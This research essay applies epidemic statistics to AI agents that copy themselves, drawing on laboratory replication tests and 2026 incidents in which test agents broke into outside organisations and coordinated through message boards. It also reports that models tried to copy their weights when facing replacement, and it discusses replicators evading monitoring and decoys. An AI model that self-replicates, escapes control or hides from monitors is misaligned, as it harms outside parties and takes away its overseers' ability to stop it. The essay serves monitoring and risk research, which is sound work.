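In laboratory tests, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) have broken into prepared machines and installed working copies of themselves, and some of those copies have done the same. In the real incidents of 2026, by contrast, developers or testers had launched the agents that attacked outside organisations, and some of these agents passed instructions to one another. Epidemic statistics only make sense for events that cause more events of the same kind, so it matters whether the agents in each case copied themselves, passed on instructions or only carried out attacks.

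### Four kinds of event

An AI replicator is an AI system that launches copies of itself without authorization, and those copies can do the same. A report that AI has "escaped" or "spread" may or may not describe a replicator.

| Event | What increases | Transmission? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent acts outside its permission, for example by breaking into a server | The systems it can reach | No |
| A developer launches many agents | Running agents | No |
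| Malicious instructions pass from one agent to another | Agents that follow the instructions | Yes |
| An agent starts a copy that can itself make copies | Running agents | Yes, and also replication |

A mass launch is like a rise in introductions. If a company runs 10,000 agents one week and 20,000 the next, the number that break rules may double even though no agent has influenced another.

Instructions can spread without any change in the number of agents. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which a malicious prompt spread between applications built on language models while the models stayed where they were. This kind of spread and replication have separate reproduction numbers, because a case of the first is an agent that has taken up the instructions and a case of the second is a new running copy.

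*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines replication more narrowly. Under its definition, an agent replicates only if it installs a complete working replica, including the model's weights, on other machines without human supervision. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that the model needs to run. The definition leaves out an agent that opens an account with the model's developer and starts another instance there. Such an agent could multiply too, but the developer could shut down all the copies from one place, whereas someone would have to find and disable each copy that carries its own weights.

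### What models can do in tests

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described the danger in 2024 as "rogue replication", in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. The following year, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, turned the idea into a set of tests called *RepliBench*. It divides replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, installing them on new machines, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping the copies running outside human control.

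The best of seven models scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on nine groups when only the hardest versions were counted. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds in about 7% of attempts would score just over 50%. Every model failed the identity checks that banks and other financial services use. Models also struggled to set up lasting copies and to get past realistic protection of the weights. AISI tested each ability separately, and argued that a model that fails some of the tasks probably cannot replicate, but that a model that passes them all might still be unable to combine the abilities.

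Other researchers had already tested whole sequences, but they gave the agent access to the new machine. In one such 2025 test by Pan and collaborators, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) copied itself in 70% of attempts. Air and colleagues instead made the agent break into the machine first, and counted an attempt as successful if the copy answered requests.

| Model | What it installed | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all runs |
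|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 13% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |

Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them install a Qwen model instead. The 81% figure therefore does not measure self-replication. The second generation would consist of Qwen agents, which succeed much less often than Claude. I calculated the last column from the published counts.

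Air and colleagues then tested whether the copies could copy themselves in turn. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of attempts at the second step and 6% at the third, again leaving out refusals. Given the 19% success rate at the first step, about one start in 1,000 would lead to a third copy if each step were attempted once. Each step used a different target, so the falling rates don't show that copies get worse. In a stricter version, where the agent itself had to launch its successor, two of 32 runs succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 20%.

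The longest chain ran on four rented machines across three continents. Qwen3.6-27B started on the first, and three successive copies followed in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per generation. In epidemic terms, this is a chain of four cases that could not branch, because the researchers gave each machine only one next target. They ended the experiment while the last copy could still continue.

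These tests are good evidence that current open-weight models can replicate under easy conditions. Each target had a single, simple weakness, no defences and the kind of powerful graphics processor the model needed. The agents didn't have to pay for anything or hide, and the researchers had told them to copy themselves. The success rate in these tests is therefore not an estimate of R.

The October 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* is more sceptical and rates the evidence for autonomous replication as speculative and conflicting. Its rating rests on two 2025 studies, Pan and collaborators' test and RepliBench, neither of which required an agent to break into a machine and then copy itself. But its main objection is that nobody has shown replication that continues without human help while the agent has to find resources and avoid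 detection, and this also applies to Air and colleagues' work.

Other studies have tested whether models try to replicate without being told to. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the tested models attempted it under operational pressure, and a 2024 study in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere when told they would be replaced. They also note that Anthropic and OpenAI have both given replication a smaller role in their safety policies. OpenAI no longer uses test results on this ability to decide whether a model can be released.

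### Three incidents in 2026

The best-documented incidents all came to light in July 2026 and took place during tests of hacking ability, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The table classifies them using the organisations' own accounts and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

| Incident | Introductions | Later generations | What ended it |
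|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and one of them set up the main message board | Instructions passed through at least two steps | Many runs stopped on 12 July for unknown reasons, and Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July |
| Anthropic's model publishes a malicious software package | One test run | 15 systems ran the package, with no reported spread from them | The package registry removed it after about an hour |
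| Agents in AISI's tests act against real people and organisations | One agent left instructions in public | Later agents used them, but AISI's summary doesn't say how many | AISI stopped all runs within an hour of an alert |

The Hugging Face incident involved the most communication between agents. METR found that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. The number of agents using the board grew partly because OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, so the growth doesn't measure how fast the plan spread. An agent could also take up the plan by reading the board, without any particular agent recruiting it, much as people can fall ill after drinking from the same well. Some instructions passed directly between agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received tasks that traced back to one coordinating agent, and agents often handed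 parts of their tasks to others.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of the units that process datasets on Hugging Face's servers. Those units ran a small control program that received commands from agents elsewhere, so they don't count as 41 copies of a model.

OpenAI's account also describes earlier signs. Agents in training runs had begun leaving notes for one another in May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a hacking test but decided not to stop it. They took the compromised system offline on 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had a new message board. OpenAI says these agents had been trained while the earlier board was in use, so the habit may have carried over through training. On 19 July, agents from another internal model regained administrator access to an OpenAI system by using material that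 earlier agents had left behind. This activity led OpenAI to discover the break-in, and between 20 and 25 July it stopped the tests and then all use of the main model involved.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in the second incident, 15 systems downloaded a package from a public registry in an hour. No AI model was running in the package, so these rapid downloads were not the spread of an AI agent. The agent used credentials stolen from one of those systems to get further into a company's network, but this only extended a single agent's access. Anthropic states that the model did not copy itself out of its test environment.

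Anthropic found the package while reviewing 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to unauthorised access to real organisations. In four of the six, agents attacked the same company. These agents had the same task and the same faulty setup, which gave them internet access by mistake, so the attacks could cluster without any transmission between runs.

AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, most of them part of one long effort by a single agent. Treating them as 19 independent events would exaggerate the number of introductions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, which is transmission between agents, although no agent copied itself. Agents also tried to plant instructions for outside AI systems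 to follow. AISI found no real-world harm from any of the actions.

Unsanctioned actions occurred in 8% of AISI's runs and in about one in 23,500 of the runs Anthropic reviewed. These figures can't be compared directly because AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and used a single difficult challenge, while Anthropic searched a large archive of varied tests for break-ins at real organisations.

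### What the public record contains

The public AI Incident Database (2026) lists the software package as incident 1628. The entry names the developer, the organisations that used the system, the parties harmed and the AI systems involved. It also lists 16 reports, which are published articles about the incident, not infected machines or agents. The database has a separate entry for another break-in described in the same Anthropic announcement.

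The database dates the entry for the package 30 July, when Anthropic published its findings, because it uses the disclosure date when it has no date for the event. Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April. A chart based on disclosure dates would show a burst of incidents in late July, partly because OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to search its old records two days later. This is the problem of changing surveillance that O'Dea and Drake studied in disease reports.

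Victims' reports would not have filled the gap. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations its models had broken into, and neither had noticed the break-in. In AISI's case, general security monitoring raised the alert, because nobody was watching the agents' actions as the tests ran.

Investigators also have to ask whether any agent started a copy of itself and how many others each agent recruited. The seven questions OpenAI and METR agreed on for the Hugging Face investigation included neither. They covered, among other things, which models took part, what the agents' reasoning was and whether they collaborated. METR did collect about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, from which someone might be able to reconstruct at least part of who passed instructions to whom.

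## What incident records would show AI replicators nearing self-sustaining spread?

Incident records could show AI replicators nearing the threshold for self-sustaining spread only if investigators could distinguish the agents that escaped, or that someone released, from the copies those agents made. Investigators could then estimate R, the average number of lasting copies each copy makes, from the sizes of the chains of copies, as is done for monkeypox. They cannot estimate R from the number of incidents alone, because that number also rises when developers run more agents. No documented incident of 2026 included a replicator, so there are no real chains to analyse yet.

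### From infections to copies

| Epidemic term | Meaning for AI replicators |
|---|---|
| Case | A running agent that could make copies of itself |
| Introduction | An escape or a deliberate release |
| New infection (a "birth") | A copy that starts and lasts long enough to try copying itself |
| Recovery (a "death") | A shutdown, an expired account or a loss of funds |
| Transmission chain | One escape or release and all the copies that descend from it |
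| R | The average number of lasting copies that one copy makes |

*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) defines a case similarly. It counts active AI systems that can help to add more systems, and excludes machines, processes and stored files. An agent that moves to another server is still one case, and a controlling agent and its subagents together count as one. The paper also counts existing agents that a replicator recruits, whereas the previous section treated such recruitment as the spread of instructions.

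Their simplest model shows how births and deaths combine. In each interval, an agent's attempt to add others succeeds with probability q, and a success adds κ agents on average. A fraction μ of all agents is lost per interval, so an agent lasts 1/μ intervals on average. Therefore

R = κq/μ.

If each successful replication adds one agent and a fifth of agents disappear per interval, a success rate of 10% gives an R of 0.5, and a rate of 20% gives an R of 1, which is the threshold.

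An escaped agent that never tries to copy itself is a transmission chain with one member, like a traveller who infects nobody. R therefore depends on how often agents try to copy themselves as well as how often they succeed. Air and colleagues separate these two factors, and their experiments measure only the second. If a new model tried more often, R would rise even if the model were no better at copying itself.

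### Has anyone analysed AI agents this way?

No preprint published since 2025 seems to look for early warning signals in records of AI agents. The closest work, *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), simulates how malicious instructions spread between AI assistants whose users exchange files. An assistant reads a file, stores the instructions in its memory and later writes them into a new file, which another assistant reads.

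In 12 simulations with 30 assistants each, an assistant infected early passed the instructions to 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. R then fell below 1 as uninfected assistants ran out. Transmission was uneven. 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, and the top 20% caused 69% of transmissions. Both figures are close to those expected with a dispersion parameter k of 1, so transmission was less uneven than for monkeypox, where k is about 0.36.

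The simulation shows that researchers can apply epidemic measures to AI agents when they can see every transmission. It doesn't test a warning signal, because R was above 1 from the start. It also tracks the spread of instructions among a fixed number of assistants, rather than growth in the number of assistants.

### The minimum record

An analyst would need seven pieces of information about each agent.

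| Field | What the analyst cannot do without it |
|---|---|
| Origin or parent | Separate introductions from copies. Forty agents could mean 20 introductions at R = 0.5 or 40 introductions at R = 0. |
| Start time | Measure the generation time, or see whether recent chains are larger than earlier ones. |
| End time and cause | Tell a finished chain from one that is still growing, or estimate how long copies last. |
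| Model version | Avoid a misleading average. If 50 chains come from a version with R = 0.3 and 50 from one with R = 0.9, the pooled estimate is 0.825. |
| Host type | Notice that copies are spreading on one kind of machine, such as rented servers, while they die out on another. |
| Method of discovery | Correct for missed copies. Random detection makes chains look too small, while searching outwards from known copies makes them look too large on average. |
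| Effort spent looking | Tell a rise in copies from a rise in searching. |

The origin is the most important field in the record and may be the hardest to establish. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith describe the same difficulty with monkeypox, where investigators could not always tell whether a mother had caught the virus from her child or from the same infected meat as the child. Similarly, identical models on two servers could be a parent and its copy or two separate releases.

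Investigators can estimate R if they know which introduction each copy descends from, even if they can't identify its parent. Each copy in Air and colleagues' longest chain received the original prompt, and a shared prompt like that could identify the whole chain. File transfer records would be less complete, because some agents in those experiments downloaded the weights from a public website instead of copying them from their own machine, so there was no large transfer between parent and copy.

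It can also be hard to tell when a chain has ended. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, some chains paused for more than 20 time steps and then resumed because infected files were still in circulation. A stored copy of a replicator could restart a chain in the same way. Investigators would have to decide how long a chain must be inactive before they count it as finished, and apply the same rule to every chain.

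The last two fields matter because search methods are changing. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which examines how public information could reveal a loss of control over AI, the signs found so far come from chat transcripts and logs, and traces in computing infrastructure remain largely unexplored. If investigators start examining unusual spending on servers, they may find agents that had been running for months, and the better search would make cases appear to rise suddenly.

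Someone also has to check the reports for rumours and duplicates. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes a system that compares each report of an AI security incident with a primary source and has two AI models from different vendors classify it. "Replication" in the title means repeating an incident under controlled conditions, not self-copying. A similar check could keep rumours and duplicates out of a record of replicators, but it couldn't add a parent or an end time that nobody had noted.

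### A worked example with 20 chains

Suppose a complete record contains 20 finished chains with 40 agents in total. The estimate of R is 1 − 20/40 = 0.5. Nobody knows how unevenly real replicators would copy themselves, but with the monkeypox value of k, the 95% interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.84, as in the earlier example. These 20 chains could therefore come from replicators that hardly spread or from replicators close to the threshold.

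An analyst needs many more chains to distinguish an R of 0.5 from an R of 0.8. If the value of 0.5 is already well established from long experience, about 50 new chains give an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. If the analyst has to estimate both values, about 100 chains are needed from before the rise and 100 from after it, containing about 700 agents in total. With k = 1, as in the simulation, about 30 new chains are enough in the first case, and 60 before and 60 after in the second. These are large-sample approximations, and a few very long chains could make them inaccurate.

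Now suppose that the number of escapes and releases doubles.

| Situation | Introductions a year | True R | Agents a year | Estimate from chain sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 0.5 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Introductions double | 40 | 0.5 | 80 | 0.5 |
| R rises instead | 20 | 0.75 | 80 | 0.75 |

The incident count doubles in both of the later situations, but the threshold has come nearer only in the last, where the copies themselves have become better at spreading. In the other, developers would need to improve containment. The number of agents running at any moment is just as ambiguous, as it is in Brett and colleagues' model.

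### Estimating R from its parts

Researchers don't have to wait for escaped replicators. They can also estimate R by multiplying its parts:

R = attempts per day × chance that an attempt produces a lasting copy × days that a copy runs.

Controlled tests can measure the middle term, which was 27% for Qwen3.6-27B in Air and colleagues' tests. If a copy ran for a day and made an attempt every 54 minutes, the pace of that model's longest chain, it would make about 27 attempts, and R would be about 7. But the test targets were easy, so the same result is compatible with an R far above or far below the threshold of 1. If only one machine in a hundred were like the test targets and all attempts on the rest failed, R would be about 0.07.

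Measuring how often agents adopt a harmful instruction is not enough to estimate R, because R also depends on how many other agents each affected agent reaches. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave agents a half-finished harmful task and told them to continue. The agents carried out the harmful action in 40 to 95% of the scenarios, depending on the language model. In the simplest version of the paper's mathematical model, R is this kind of adoption rate multiplied by the number of agents that one affected agent reaches before it is stopped. At those rates, R would be 0.4 to 0.95 if each affected agent reached one other agent, and 1.2 to 2.85 if it reached three. Wu and colleagues warn against inferring R from a one-step test and say that measuring contact and recovery rates requires experiments with whole groups of agents.

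*AgentWorm* (2026) shows how much an estimate of R can depend on quantities that weren't measured. It calculates that an infected agent infects 2.0 to 4.2 others per round, using measured success rates and an assumption that each agent contacts five others per round. It also assumes that operators clear 5% of infections per round, which gives an R of 21 to 32. If operators instead clear half of infections per round, a scenario the study also considers, its formula gives an R of only 1.6 to 2.4.

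*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) argues that whether harm spreads among AI agents trading on financial markets depends only on the product of the number of contacts and the success rate per contact. Making a model ten times harder to compromise does not reduce the spread if each compromised agent can reach ten times as many others. Likewise, better-protected servers might not lower R for replicators if each copy attacked more of them.

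Chain sizes avoid these assumptions because they already reflect everything that helps or stops a copy, including defenders, but they can be measured only after replicators have escaped. Researchers could combine the two methods. Suppose incident records put R at 0.3 for one model, and its successor succeeds twice as often in the same controlled test. If attempts and lifetimes stay the same, the successor's R should be about 0.6. Researchers need only the ratio of the two test results because the unknown factors cancel out. This assumes that success on difficult real targets grows in the same proportion as success in the test, which could easily be wrong.

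### New models can move R in jumps

Early warning signals depend on R changing gradually, but new model releases may make it jump. Three successive versions of Claude Opus, the last two released only three months apart, succeeded in 6%, 16% and 81% of Air and colleagues' tests, excluding refusals. If a copy made two such attempts in its lifetime, R would rise from about 0.1 to 0.3 to 1.6, and no value close to the threshold of 1 would appear in the records. The models were installing Qwen rather than themselves, so these figures only illustrate the size of a jump.

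Separate records for each version would stop old chains from hiding the change, but they would not cover unreleased models, so developers have to test those before release. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* describes a process that rebuilds past incidents as tests and reruns them on each new model. A developer could rerun tests of self-copying in the same way and compare the results with those of earlier versions.

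R can still drift between releases as operators repair vulnerable servers, computing prices change, and people build better tools around already public models. An open-weight model can stay in use for years, so its R could rise gradually even though its weights never change. Incident records are better suited to detecting these slower changes.

### Copies can spread faster than weekly reports

At 54 minutes per generation, a week contains about 188 generations. A chain could begin, grow and end between two weekly reports. Even at R = 0.9, a disturbance would shrink to 37% of its size in about nine hours, so the number of copies in one week would be almost useless for predicting the number in the next. The formula for the birth-death-immigration process gives a weekly autocorrelation of practically zero at R = 0.9 and only 0.15 at R = 0.99.

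Automatic logs could solve much of this problem, because computers can record the start and end of a process to the second. Analysts should then measure time in generations instead of weeks, so that an autocorrelation at a lag of one generation would mean the same for a replicator that copies itself every hour as for one that takes a month. They can measure chain sizes without any timing data.

Fast replication helps satisfy the theory's assumption that R changes slowly. If two model releases are three months apart, about 2,400 generations of 54 minutes fit between them, which would give the fluctuations ample time to adjust to R. If a generation took a month, the fluctuations would have almost no time to adjust.

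### Better replicators may also hide better

Unlike a virus, an AI agent might look for signs of monitoring and avoid them. Suppose that R rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while the share of agents that investigators find falls from 80% to 32%. With 20 introductions a year, the number of agents rises from 40 to 100, but investigators find 32 in both years.

Chain sizes would still show part of the change. If investigators could trace every agent they found to its introduction, the estimate of R would rise from 0.47 to 0.70, assuming k = 0.36 and the same chance of detection for every copy. They would still notice the larger chains because they would probably find at least one or two members of each. But if they couldn't link the agents they found from a partly hidden chain, they would mistake them for separate introductions, and the estimate could fall.

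To help measure what the search misses, researchers could put harmless test agents on a closed copy of a network and see how many the usual monitoring finds. If it finds six out of 20, the detection rate is about 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 15 to 52%. Researchers could then estimate from the 32 known agents that the true total is between roughly 60 and 220. Decoy servers could provide a second measure, since researchers know how many they have set up and can record every attack on them without waiting for a victim to report it.

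Neither method fully resolves the objection. A test agent that doesn't try to hide is easier to find than a replicator that does, and a capable replicator may recognise a decoy. Either problem would make monitoring look more effective than it is.

### Copies that pay for themselves

An infection needs contact with susceptible people, but an AI agent could earn money and rent a server without breaking into one. Its R would then depend on profit. For example, a copy that earns $30 a day, pays $25 a day for its server and runs for 20 days saves $100. If a new copy costs $200 to set up, R is 0.5. If earnings rise by 17%, to $35 a day, the copy saves $200 and R doubles to 1.

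R has the same meaning for AI replicators as for infections, and chain sizes would provide an estimate of it. The birth-death-immigration process might fit replicators better than infections, because it assumes that hosts never run short. However, R could change quickly for every copy at once if server prices fell or a new kind of paid work appeared, so incident records would have to include how each copy obtained its server. Competition could eventually limit spread as immunity does, if more copies competing for the same work reduced what each one earned.

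### One switch for many copies

Copies may also depend on a shared account, in which case the provider can end them all by closing it. Suppose each copy makes 1.2 lasting copies on average, but the provider closes the account after three generations of copying. The average chain contains 1 + 1.2 + 1.44 + 1.73 = 5.4 agents. The usual formula for estimating R from average chain size then gives 0.81, although the replicator was above the threshold until the account was closed.

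The record needs to state why each chain ended. If the provider stopped a chain, the analyst should treat it as unfinished and estimate R from the generations before the provider acted. *Share-Borne AI Virus* makes a similar correction for chains cut off when a simulation ended. For one of its models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 65 of 69 runs were cut off this way, so an uncorrected analysis would have badly underestimated how far the instructions could travel.

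A shared switch that can shut off every copy is good for safety while it lasts, but copies that carry their own model weights may not have one. Records of replication chains that one provider stopped would therefore be poor evidence about such copies.

### When a larger group has a higher R

Crawley and Tanaka raise a further problem that ordinary chain sizes could miss completely. If agents cooperate, a larger group may be better at breaking into computers, so R would rise with the number of agents. In their illustrative example, a group of 16 has a 10% success rate but needs 20% to sustain itself, so R is 0.5. By their formula, R is about 0.8 for a group of 100 and reaches 1 at about 463 agents. Groups below that size die out and larger ones grow, even when the model and defences are the same.

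This resembles the backward bifurcation described earlier. An estimate of R = 0.5 from 100 small chains might be correct and still give no warning of what would happen if 500 cooperating agents were released. The record should therefore also include how many agents were working together.

The figure of 463 depends heavily on how much each additional agent helps, and it is not a forecast. The only public data that Crawley and Tanaka could use for cybersecurity tasks cover groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents. Their fits to one benchmark would put the threshold in the example anywhere from about 90 to 1,800 agents. That benchmark tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws, not whether they can set up more agents. If communication became a bottleneck, there might be no threshold.

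Crawley and Tanaka propose testing larger and larger groups of AI agents in controlled environments before anyone deploys groups of that size, and repeating the tests for each new generation of models. They point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, far more than the 16 in its published cybersecurity results.

### Will there be a subcritical period to observe?

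Monitoring can give a warning only if weak replicators escape before strong ones do. One reason to expect this is that self-copying requires an agent to succeed at several tasks, and the models tested in *RepliBench* were much better at some of them than at others. Another is that weaker open-weight models are available to far more people than the strongest models. Early replicators might therefore make a few copies before running out of money or losing their servers, leaving a record of short chains.

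But someone who plans a deliberate release can keep improving a replicator in private until its copies last, so the first release that anyone else sees could already have an R above 1. Accidental escapes could also start above 1 if they involve a developer's newest model. In Air and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 failed in all 85 runs in which it did not refuse, and GPT-5.4, released four months later, succeeded in 12 of 36. A fivefold jump like the one between the last two Claude versions would raise R past 1 from any starting value above 0.2. At R = 0.2, 20 introductions produce only about five copies, probably too few to suggest an approaching epidemic.

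R could jump so much from one model to the next that a lack of short chains is not a sign of safety. Incident records can still put an upper limit on R, but only if they count the escapes that led to no copies. If 20 agents escaped, and investigators followed each one to its end and found that none had made a lasting copy, R would probably be below about 0.19, assuming k = 0.36. A fivefold jump from 0.19 would leave the next model just under the threshold, but a tenfold jump would take it over.
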